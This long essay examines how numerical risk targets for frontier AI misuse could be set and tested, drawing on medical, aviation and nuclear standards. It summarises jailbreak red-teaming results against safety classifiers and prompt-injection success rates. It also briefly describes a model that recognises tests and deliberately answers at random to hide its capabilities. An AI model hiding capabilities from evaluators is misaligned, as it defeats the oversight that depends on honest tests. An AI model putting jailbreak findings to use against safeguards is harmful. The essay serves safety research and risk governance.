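Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, a manufacturer first sets criteria for acceptable risk and tries to meet them. The manufacturer may argue that the benefits outweigh a risk only if the risk still fails those criteria and further control is not practicable. According to the draft guidance quoted in Pharma Intelligence's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard*, this argument should rest on objective evidence, not on "purely theoretical risks and benefits".

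The manufacturer must also consider all the remaining risks together. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains that several small risks, each acceptable alone, can combine into an unexpectedly large one. European law is stricter than the standard about individual risks. According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, the law requires manufacturers to keep adding controls until more controls would not reduce the risk further or would worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

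Anthropic's comparison of risks with benefits resembles only the final step of this process, because the company does not first have to show that further safeguards were impracticable. Similarly, when Google publishes a model's weights, it can accept less security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of publication outweigh the risks.

Medical devices and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. A patient with a pacemaker receives most of the benefit, faces most of the danger and has usually agreed to the operation. The users of an AI model receive much of its benefit, but the victims of an attack might never have used it. AI developers currently face a looser test than device manufacturers, and this difference is a reason to make it stricter than the manufacturers' test.

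### Who sets the limit

The table shows which AI rules come closest to each of these older ones.

| Established rule | Closest AI counterpart | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB: at least as safe as a comparable system | The EU code's lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models; Google's comparison with other public models | A minimum safety record for the model used as the reference |
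| Minimum endogenous mortality: no significant addition to existing risk | Anthropic's recommendation to the industry; Meta's 2025 framework | A definition of "significant" as an amount of risk |
| ALARP below an upper limit | OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"; Google's "acceptable level", with measures proportionate to the risk | A stated upper limit, and a test for when the company may stop adding safeguards |
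| ISO 14971: benefits as a last resort | Anthropic's comparison of risks with benefits | Proof that the company has first done everything practicable |

In some industries, as in AI, companies set their own limits. Norwegian oil companies have to set their own acceptance criteria for major accidents. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012) opposes this practice. Ersdal, in a presentation for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, observes that "weak criteria" are the right choice for a business, because they are easier to meet and strict ones may only create trouble for the company. He adds that fixed criteria generally don't encourage companies to reduce risk further, and that ALARP, the alternative, rarely works as intended unless someone regulates the process.

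An AI developer has the same reason to choose a lenient limit, and if it promises only "acceptable" risk, it can do so without telling anyone. A return-to-baseline standard gives it less freedom, because it can't choose how much risk existed before its model. The company can still choose a convenient baseline or a generous tolerance, so the standard constrains it only if it publishes both before testing the model.

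## Setting a numerical target for the remaining risk

Neither the developers' policies nor the laws described above set a risk target. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a technical workshop, says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right danger but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a form for the target: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Besides values for X and Y, the target needs a period, a territory and a baseline from which to measure the rise. It also needs a rule for deciding whether the model caused the damage, because a criminal may use a model in an attack that would have succeeded without it.

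### Which harm, and how to count it

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest different measures for different dangers, since deaths are a natural measure for biological weapons and money is a natural measure for cyberattacks. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a described scenario with a probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Such a target is easier to write but leaves room for dispute, since "damage" could mean an hour's power cut in one town or the loss of a national grid.

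A definition of catastrophe that mixes deaths and money is hard to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and defined a catastrophe as an outcome such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion and kill nobody, so these forecasts don't show how likely the experts thought mass deaths were.

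The experts also judged that several risks would stay at 10% or more even after mitigation, a level the study calls unacceptable under most approaches to risk governance. Spread evenly over five years, 10% is about 2% a year. These figures are forecasts, though, and no published survey seems to have asked experts what yearly probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept.

A target can limit either the probability of a harm or the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the severity. American rules for commercial space launches limit the expected loss to 0.0001 casualties among the public per launch. If society tolerates an added 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss is ten deaths a year. At the same probability, the expected loss from an attack that kills 100 million is 10,000 deaths a year, so a target for only one size of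 attack doesn't limit the risk from larger ones.

A regulator could keep the expected loss constant, so that an attack with ten times as many victims must be ten times less likely. The Dutch guideline for sites that handle hazardous materials is stricter because people are especially averse to large accidents. It lowers the permitted probability with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. The table applies both rules to the invented target.

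| Deaths in one attack | Yearly limit if expected deaths stay at ten | Yearly limit under the square rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |

Nobody could show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 10 billion. Expected loss is even harder to use for human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety cases with practice in older industries, notes that the severity would appear to be infinite, however small the probability. If one counts only the eight billion people now alive, the severity is finite, and a limit of ten expected deaths a year would allow a yearly probability of 1 in 800 million. Counting future generations as well gives a much lower figure. For harms on this scale, a separate limit on probability is more workable, because people can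 agree on it without agreeing on how bad extinction would be.

Ten expected deaths a year is also a number few companies would want to publish. A company that did so would seem to be planning for those deaths, while a competitor that promised "acceptable" risk would not. But a company that releases a risky model has accepted some number of expected deaths, even if it hasn't calculated how many. Campos and colleagues observe that developers already set their risk tolerance implicitly when they choose safeguards, in a way that most outsiders can't interpret. If the developer of the invented model published its figure of 90 expected deaths a year, other people could object to it.

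### The period, the unit and the people at risk

Most safety limits are set per year. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit should be lower if it covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of harm. For example, a limit of 1 in 10,000 for biological attacks alone is looser than the same limit for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control combined.

A limit for each model is simple to apply when a model is released, but it lets a company add more risk by running more models. If each model may add 1 in 10,000 a year and the company keeps ten in service, it may add about 1 in 1,000 a year. A limit for each developer avoids this, provided it covers older models and any whose weights the company has published and can no longer withdraw. Even then, the total grows whenever another developer enters the market. Only a limit on the whole industry's contribution prevents that, and someone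 has to divide that limit among the developers.

A risk limit per use, like the airlines' limit per flight hour, would not work well for misuse. An aircraft's exposure to mechanical failure roughly doubles when it flies twice as many hours, but answering twice as many homework questions doesn't make a chatbot more useful to terrorists. One attacker might need only a few dozen answers.

The target must also specify whose deaths or losses count. A national regulator that counted only deaths in its own country would ignore most victims of a pandemic. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, add that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford to repair may be catastrophic in a poorer one. A limit in dollars would treat the poorer country's loss as no worse, and perhaps as smaller, because its infrastructure probably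 cost less to build.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators reached their figures

Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures, an admittedly arbitrary round number, and divided the limit equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion flight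 hours for each.

US nuclear regulators had far fewer accidents to count, which makes their problem more like that of AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It wanted nuclear power to be no more dangerous than competing ways of generating electricity, such as coal. It also decided that an accident at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile already faced. The 0.1% reflected a judgment about how small an added risk must be before it stops mattering. The commission set a similar limit for cancer deaths, averaged over everyone within 10 miles of the plant. It had first proposed 50 miles, and the smaller radius stopped distant people from diluting the risk to those close by.

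Deaths around a plant depend on the weather, the evacuation and other factors, so the commission also adopted a working limit that engineers could check more easily. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers can estimate how often such damage would occur from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, even if no reactor of that design has had an accident. The limit applies to each reactor, so a country with a hundred reactors that each just met it would expect one damaged core a century.

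Like HSE's limits on individual risk, the commission's 0.1% rule would be far too loose for AI. It allowed each neighbour of a nuclear plant an added risk of death of about 1 in 2 million a year. The rule protects the public from nuclear accidents because few people live within a mile of a reactor, but the same risk to each of the world's eight billion people would mean about 4,000 expected deaths a year.

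AI developers lack the kind of accident data behind the aviation figure and the kind of component failure rates that engineers use to check the nuclear limit. An aircraft design may fly for decades, but a developer may replace its best model within months, before much evidence about it accumulates.

An even larger difference is that a risk target for AI misuse has to cover deliberate attacks, which the aviation and nuclear targets exclude. The aviation figure covers equipment failures but not hijackings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. Unlike equipment, attackers look for ways around safeguards, and one whose first jailbreak fails will try others.

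The International Center for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* explains that government and third-party inspectors examine nuclear facilities at the start and repeatedly afterwards, whereas AI risk management relies mainly on the companies themselves. An estimate that a limit has been met is more credible when someone other than the operator has checked it.

### Turning a target into something a company can test

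Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues don't recommend that companies base release decisions directly on a risk target. They recommend that a company should:

1. set a limit on risk;
2. work out, with models of how harm could occur, what capabilities would push the risk past that limit;
3. set its capability thresholds there;
4. rely mainly on those thresholds when it makes decisions.

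Nuclear regulators do something similar when they use core damage as a substitute for deaths. This approach gives the company a reason for setting its capability threshold at a particular level. The company also makes the hardest estimate before it has a finished model to sell. But making the estimate earlier doesn't make it more reliable. If the company wrongly assumes that few people would attempt an attack, it will set the threshold too high, and each model that passes the test will carry the same error.

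Koessler and colleagues would give risk targets a more direct role if risk estimates improved. Their method also needs an extra step to set a limit on how much risk may remain after safeguards, because a capability threshold only determines when safeguards are necessary.

Campos and colleagues add that step. They turn the target into paired thresholds for danger and safeguards, the arrangement that Stelling and colleagues looked for in company policies. A key risk indicator might be a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and the matching key control indicator the number of successful jailbreaks a month. A company that crosses the first threshold without meeting the second must put development on hold. The target, the danger and the safeguards are linked, so that fixing any two determines the third. In the terms of the earlier formula:

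permitted addition to risk = (1 − *e*) × (unmitigated − baseline)

Suppose a developer may add 0.002 percentage points of risk a year, and the best safeguards it can build remove 99% of the added risk. It may then release a model that would add up to 0.2 points without safeguards. If its next model would add 0.9 points without safeguards, it must either improve them until they remove 99.8% or withhold the model. Campos and colleagues think companies will often face this choice, because they have few safeguards against the worst risks and can more easily control how capable their models are.

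One proposal is to ask panels of experts to connect test scores to probabilities. For instance, a panel could judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise by ten percentage points a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Unlike most current benchmarks, one made of those tasks would indicate real-world risk.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* includes a fictional example of a complete rule. If a model solves 60% of the challenges in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the developer must maintain level 3 on a scale of security against theft of the model's weights, to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. The example has the right parts but misses a route to harm, which is easy to do. Protecting the weights doesn't stop criminals from opening an account and using the model on the company's own servers. The framework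 elsewhere calls for separate indicators for misuse of deployed models, and a real rule would need one here. It also acknowledges that current methods can't easily establish how a model's capabilities relate to risk.

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose figures that a company could apply sooner. They would consider a model's risk intolerable if the model raised an attacker's chance of success with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack. They propose the same 25-point threshold for increases in ratings of an attack plan's accuracy or completeness. The risk would also be intolerable if the model took a novice halfway to expert performance and the gain was at least ten points.

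These figures limit uplift but don't account for how many people would attempt an attack. If ten groups a year made a serious attempt, a rise of 24 percentage points in each group's chance of success would be within the limit and lead to 2.4 more successful attacks a year. If one group tried every thousand years, the same rise would add 0.024 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack. A limit on each stage can also allow a large increase overall. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all four is about 6%. A model that raised each chance to 74% would stay under the limit at every stage, but the novice's overall chance would rise to about 30%. That is almost five times as high, yet the increase of 24 points would also be within a limit on overall uplift.

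The Berkeley group intended its limits to be cautious, and in one respect they are stricter than a target for residual risk. In early 2025 it argued that some thresholds should ignore safeguards because attackers could get past virtually all of them. A company could not make a model over such a threshold eligible for release by improving its classifiers. This makes sense if safeguards barely work, but it gives a company no credit for effective ones.

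The group's figure for deception is more tentative. Unless there is strong evidence that a model is aligned, the group would treat the risk as intolerable if the model could tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, because a model that recognises a test could hide what it can do. Random guessing would score 50%, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model could answer at random to stay below the limit.

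### Dividing a target among developers

Suppose again that society tolerates an added 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.01 percentage points, and divides this equally among five developers. Each may add 0.002 points, or 1 in 50,000. If each has one model, and each model would add 0.9 points without safeguards, the safeguards must remove this share of the added risk:

required *e* = 1 − 0.01 / (5 × 0.9) = 99.8%

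Each developer may leave about 1/450 of the risk its model would add without safeguards. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this fraction.

| Assumption changed | Required *e* | Share of added risk that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 1 in 450 |
| One developer instead of five | 98.9% | 1 in 90 |
| Ten developers | 99.9% | 1 in 900 |
| Three equally risky models for each developer | 99.93% | 1 in 1,350 |
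| An unprotected model adds 0.09 points | 97.8% | 1 in 45 |
| An unprotected model adds 1.9 points | 99.9% | 1 in 950 |
| Society tolerates an added 1 in 1,000 | 97.8% | 1 in 45 |
| Society tolerates an added 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 1 in 4,500 |

The last column varies by a factor of 100, even though the percentages look similar. The choice of target and the estimate of unmitigated risk matter most, because each could plausibly be wrong or disputed by a factor of ten. The number of developers is easier to establish and makes less difference.

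Meeting the target would be hard under nearly all of these assumptions. The measures in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would leave about one-ninth of the added risk, which is about fifty times what the target allows. Combining safeguards would help if they failed independently. For example, if classifiers removed 95% of the added risk and access limits removed 95% of the rest, 1/400 of it would remain, which nearly meets the target. If the same skilled attackers could defeat both, much more risk would remain.

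The calculation also assumes that the total risk is the sum of the risks from the five models. The total is smaller if the same jailbreaks work on several models. If every jailbreak worked on all five, 98.9% would be enough for each developer.

A single developer can exceed the risk limit for the whole industry. If four developers meet the target and the fifth removes only 90% of the added risk, the fifth adds 0.09 points, nine times what society tolerates from all developers combined. The other four could not make up for this even by withdrawing their models. An industry-wide target therefore needs someone who can enforce it on every developer, and a company that voluntarily adopts its share can promise only to limit its own contribution.

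An equal division is simple but not obviously fair, because it allows a company with a thousand customers as much risk as one with hundreds of millions. A regulator could instead divide the total in proportion to the benefits each model brings, though this would favour established companies and require a way to measure benefits. Campos and colleagues apply the idea of a budget inside a company, which could, for example, allow more risk for coding ability than for biology. Each further division makes the limits smaller. If the 1 in 10,000 were split equally among three kinds of catastrophe, each developer's safeguards would have to remove 99.93% of the added risk for each kind.

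### Leaving room for error

Raman and colleagues describe two ways to compare an estimate with a threshold. A company can require either its average estimate or the upper end of its uncertainty range to fall below the threshold. The second rule builds in a safety margin. If the upper end is five times the average estimate, this rule reduces the permitted average estimate from 0.002 points to 0.0004 and raises the required *e* from 99.8% to about 99.96%. It also rewards better testing, because a company that narrows its range is allowed a higher average estimate, while under the first rule it gains nothing by measuring its uncertainty.

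Even an average can reveal a problem if it includes the chance that the safeguards are much worse than they seem. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its safeguards remove 99.9% of the added risk, but thinks there is a 10% chance that they remove only 90%. On average, they would leave 1.09% of the added risk, nearly five times the permitted share. Almost all of this comes from the unlikely case, so improving the safeguards in the likely case would barely help. The company would do more good by finding out whether the unlikely case is true.

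Sceptics object, with good reason, that calculations like these give guesses a false precision. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, which estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The longest interval is 23 times the shortest, and other researchers still contested the assumptions behind the range. Estimates for attacks with future AI models are unlikely to be better.

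The objection is strong when a company claims to meet a limit of 0.002 points because its estimate is 0.0019, but weaker when the estimate is far from the limit. The invented model whose safeguards remove 90% of the added risk still adds 0.09 points, which is 45 times a developer's share. It would exceed the limit even if the company had overestimated the risk tenfold. A target can therefore rule out some releases even when nobody can estimate risk to within a factor of ten. Near the limit, an honest company would have to report that it can't tell whether its model meets the target.

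A target can be set even when the estimate of the risk is uncertain. Someone can decide to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance before they know whether a particular model meets that limit, just as a city can set a limit for a pollutant before it has accurate instruments.

### Who should set the figure

Most of the proposals would leave the final choice to public authorities. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set a risk limit. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through a democratic process and, until that happens, would have each developer publish its own target after consulting the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

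Experts seem to favour sharing the task of setting thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts and ran a public consultation in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Respondents preferred that several groups set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. In another survey, which Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set them. Both surveys covered thresholds in general, so support for outside involvement doesn't imply support for any particular number.

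*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistically certifying high-risk AI systems, calls for acceptable failure rates to be decided through structured public deliberation rather than by engineers or companies. Standards bodies would then turn the chosen rates into technical requirements. The paper mainly concerns systems for tasks such as emergency response and medical triage, but its central difficulty also applies to catastrophic misuse. Society has no consensus on an acceptable rate and no accident record from which to infer one, so the deliberation would have to create the consensus.

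Setting the limit publicly would not stop a company from manipulating its estimates. If the unprotected model in the allocation example would add 0.9 points of risk, the developer needs safeguards that remove 99.8% of it. If the developer assumes that a tenth as many people would attempt an attack, its estimate of the added risk falls to 0.09 points, and the safeguards need to remove only 97.8%. The model is the same, and outsiders would struggle to prove the new assumption wrong. A company under pressure to release might even make such a change in good faith, because it looked harder for errors that delay the release than for errors that allow it.

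A regulator could reduce this problem by setting some of the assumptions along with the target. A public body with access to intelligence could estimate how many groups want to carry out an attack, what skills they have and how many people would die. Because these facts are not specific to one company's product, it could require every developer to use the same values. Each developer would then supply evidence only about what its model can do and how well its safeguards work, which outside testers can check.

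With common assumptions, a regulator could also add up the risks from different companies. It can't do this while companies use different baselines, a problem that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also raises. If one company reports adding 0.002 points compared with a search engine, and another reports the same figure compared with its competitors' latest models, the two figures can't be summed to 0.004 points, and the reports don't show whether the industry has stayed within its limit.

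## Estimating the remaining risk from safeguard tests

A company that wants to know whether a model meets a risk target has to turn the results of its safeguard tests into a probability of harm. For misuse, the simplest method is to multiply three quantities:

added risk = attempts per year × circumvention rate × uplift per successful circumvention

An attempt here means one person's or group's whole effort to cause the harm, which may involve hundreds of questions to a model. The circumvention rate and the uplift are also per attempt, not per question.

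The invented example fits this formula if 50 groups a year attempt an attack, and an unprotected model raises each group's chance of success from 0.002% to 0.02%. Without the model, the yearly risk is 50 × 0.002% = 0.1%. With an unprotected model, it is 50 × 0.02% = 1.0%. If safeguards let 5% of the groups through, the model adds 50 × 5% × 0.018 = 0.045 percentage points, for a total of 0.145%.

That total is 1.45 times the baseline, and the ratio would be the same with 5 attempts a year or 500. A company that promises to stay within a percentage of the baseline can therefore check its promise without knowing how many people want to carry out an attack. To check an absolute limit, such as a developer's share of 0.002 points, it needs that number, which is much harder to find out.

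The formula also assumes that the model doesn't lead more people to try. If the number of attempts doubled to 100, the total risk would double to 0.29%. About two thirds of the increase would come from newcomers whom the safeguards stopped but who might still succeed without the model's help.

### How many failed attacks support a claim

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail. If the true circumvention rate were *c*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *c*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *c* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but *n* attempts are too few to show that.

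| Claim | Highest circumvention rate allowed | Failed attempts needed, with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk of 0.145% in the example | 5% | About 60 |
| Risk within 10% of the baseline | 1.1% | About 270 |
| One developer's fifth of an added 1 in 10,000 | 0.22% | About 1,350 |

A single success raises these numbers by more than half, to about 95, 430 and 2,100.

Each trial in the formula is a whole attempt rather than a single question, which makes these numbers hard to manage. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) counts something as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. If each trial took 80 hours, 1,350 trials would take 108,000 hours.

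Anthropic's published tests are far smaller. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight such questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning a method that worked on more than five questions, but no method that worked on all eight.

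If each query were a trial, one success in 198,000 would put the circumvention rate below 0.0024%, about ninety times lower than the strictest claim in the table requires. The same testing would amount to only about 22 trials if each trial were 80 hours of work, and one success in 22 would only put the rate below about 20%. Counting queries greatly overstates the evidence, because testers send thousands of them in search of one method, so a company that reports only the number of queries leaves out most of the uncertainty. Counting 80-hour blocks may understate the evidence, since a real attacker would spend much of that time on things other than the safeguards.

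### Why attackers are not independent trials

The 3/*n* rule assumes that one attacker's success doesn't affect anyone else's. But someone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it, and anyone can use it until the company blocks it. Suppose a model's safeguards are perfect except that a public jailbreak defeats them for 18 days of the year. If attackers start at random times and need the model only briefly, about 5% of them will get through. To keep that share at 0.22%, the company would have to limit such periods to a total of about 19 hours a year.

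The circumvention rate therefore depends partly on how quickly jailbreaks are fixed, which a test before release can't measure. In a Risk Report, Anthropic treats publicly known universal jailbreaks as a separate threat and discusses the evidence on how available they are and how they are fixed. A short-lived jailbreak is less useful to an attacker who needs help over several months, so the 5% would be too high for that attacker.

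Test results also depend on the testers' skills and tools, and can go out of date as attackers adapt. For an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, the paid testers found no method that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and their safeguards, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a company that had finished its tests in January would have had to repeat them.

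Several safeguards can share a weakness too. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors scored the same jailbreak attempts. Two classifiers built from separate language models agreed more closely with each other than one of them did with a probe, a much simpler detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. Pairing that classifier with the probe let fewer attacks through and used less computing power than pairing it with the other classifier. A company that multiplies the failure rates of two similar classifiers will underestimate how often both fail.

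Repeated attacks on one model don't behave like independent trials. According to VentureBeat's comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's red-teaming, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some targets were evidently much easier to attack than others. These percentages shouldn't be applied to weapons, because Anthropic classes its coding tests against adaptive attackers under prompt injection, in which hostile text that a model reads is meant to redirect it. A company can't calculate a persistent attacker's chance of success from the single-attempt rate, so it has to test as many attempts as such an attacker would make.

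### How robust current safeguards are, and what they cost users

When Anthropic tested its first such classifiers, it measured the effect of each layer on a sample of the testers' prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on that system, gives these success rates:

- 16% against a model with no safeguards;
- 14% after the model had learned to refuse harmful requests;
- 2% with a classifier that also screened the questions;
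- 0.5% with another that screened the answers.

A model that would refuse nothing gave a useful answer to only 16% of these prompts. The circumvention rate for the classifiers and refusal training together is therefore 0.5/16, or about 3%, rather than 0.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four later systems. The two-stage systems check all traffic with a detector that uses little compute, then check whatever it flags with one that uses more.

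| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe (the newest) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

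The fall from 13 vulnerabilities to one is limited evidence of greater robustness, because testers sent the newest system far fewer queries. At the oldest system's rate of discovery, the newest system's 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate of the two-stage system without the probe, that chance would be about 50%. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for greater robustness.

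A robustness figure is hard to interpret without the refusal rate, because a company can always block more attacks by refusing more requests. The newest system refuses about 1 in 2,000 exchanges, and some of those refusals may be correct. Anthropic reports that the first published version refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, about 1 in 260, and used 23.7% more computing power.

Such averages don't show the burden on specialists, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifiers look for. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that safety classifiers triggered 5% of the time on one benchmark with that model, down from 42%. A company can also reduce the burden by switching flagged users to a weaker model instead of refusing their requests. Anthropic does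 this with Claude Fable 5 by sending cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

Outside testers report robustness as the effort needed to break a safeguard rather than as the rate at which attacks succeed. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for biological questions on the older system and more than 7 hours on the newer one. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also found that protection was often much weaker outside biology and that more capable models were not generally harder to attack.

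More recently, FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, ran the same automated attacks on four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the fields tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

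FAR.AI points out that this is "not a certificate of safety". Its testers held some attacks back, and the prices are based on an attacker who makes little effort and has FAR.AI's toolkit. For some models, expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold.

### Turning red-team effort into expected harm

Seven hours and $14,000 are useful figures for comparing models, but a safety case has to connect them to a probability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes inability cases, which rest on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities, from control cases, which rest on safeguards. A model that has passed its capability threshold needs a control case.

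AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps. The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and judges whether all of this is enough.

Clymer and colleagues, three of whom work at AISI, follow these steps for an imaginary developer. They replace the yes-or-no question of whether an attacker gets through with the question of how much the safeguards delay them:

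1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. Testers try to get answers, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained after each hour of work.
3. Other testers measure how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and the developer adds that time.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do.
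5. The developer calculates the expected yearly damage with the safeguarded model and subtracts the expected damage without any model.

The calculation has the same structure as the three-part formula. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers spend. Then:

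expected damage = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Safeguards change only *p*(*t*). An attacker who has obtained *r* answers from the safeguarded model has made the same progress as one with *r* answers from an unprotected model, but has also spent the time *E*(*r*) on getting past the safeguards. If attackers can use *Q* answers a day:

*p*(safeguarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unprotected) at time *r*/*Q*

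(Anyone who wants to apply the method should note that the paper's printed formula for the risk without a model contains the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If the safeguards add a working day for every answer, the work takes 80 days, and the reduction in risk depends on how many attackers give up between day 20 and day 80. But an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If that takes seven hours, the work takes about 21 days instead of 20, and the safeguards have achieved almost nothing against this attacker.

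By this reasoning, the improvement AISI measured, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, matters little against an expert but may matter a great deal against novices, who AISI expects would need far longer and who may never succeed. The same goes for FAR.AI's $14,000, since the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example may have almost $30,000 to spend.

The results also depend on testers trying as hard as attackers would. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them well for each success, and excluding anyone with shares in the company. Testers would have at least as much information about the safeguards as an attacker, and would keep testing after release.

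Continued testing is important because a safety case must hold even if its safeguards suddenly fail. The researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that appears long after release and that nobody can fix. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to use the model. A developer that could restrict access within one month would therefore do so before the risk passed the limit. This result comes from invented inputs, and the method would not work for a harm that takes only a few days or a few requests.

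Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, including that attempts are independent, that attackers ask for the same things in the same order with or without safeguards, and that a model helps only by saving time. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It may be most useful for showing a developer which inputs the decision depends on.

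### Estimating how much a successful attacker gains

Red-teaming can't measure the uplift, so researchers have tried to estimate it from capability tests and expert judgment. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven of the twenty invited specialists in AI and cybersecurity estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware with help from a model that could solve hacking challenges of a given difficulty. The researchers fitted a curve to the estimates, giving less weight to points on which the experts disagreed more. They concluded that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, might raise the likelihood of success by 5–10%. The top of that range implies twice as much added risk as the bottom, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones in the study.

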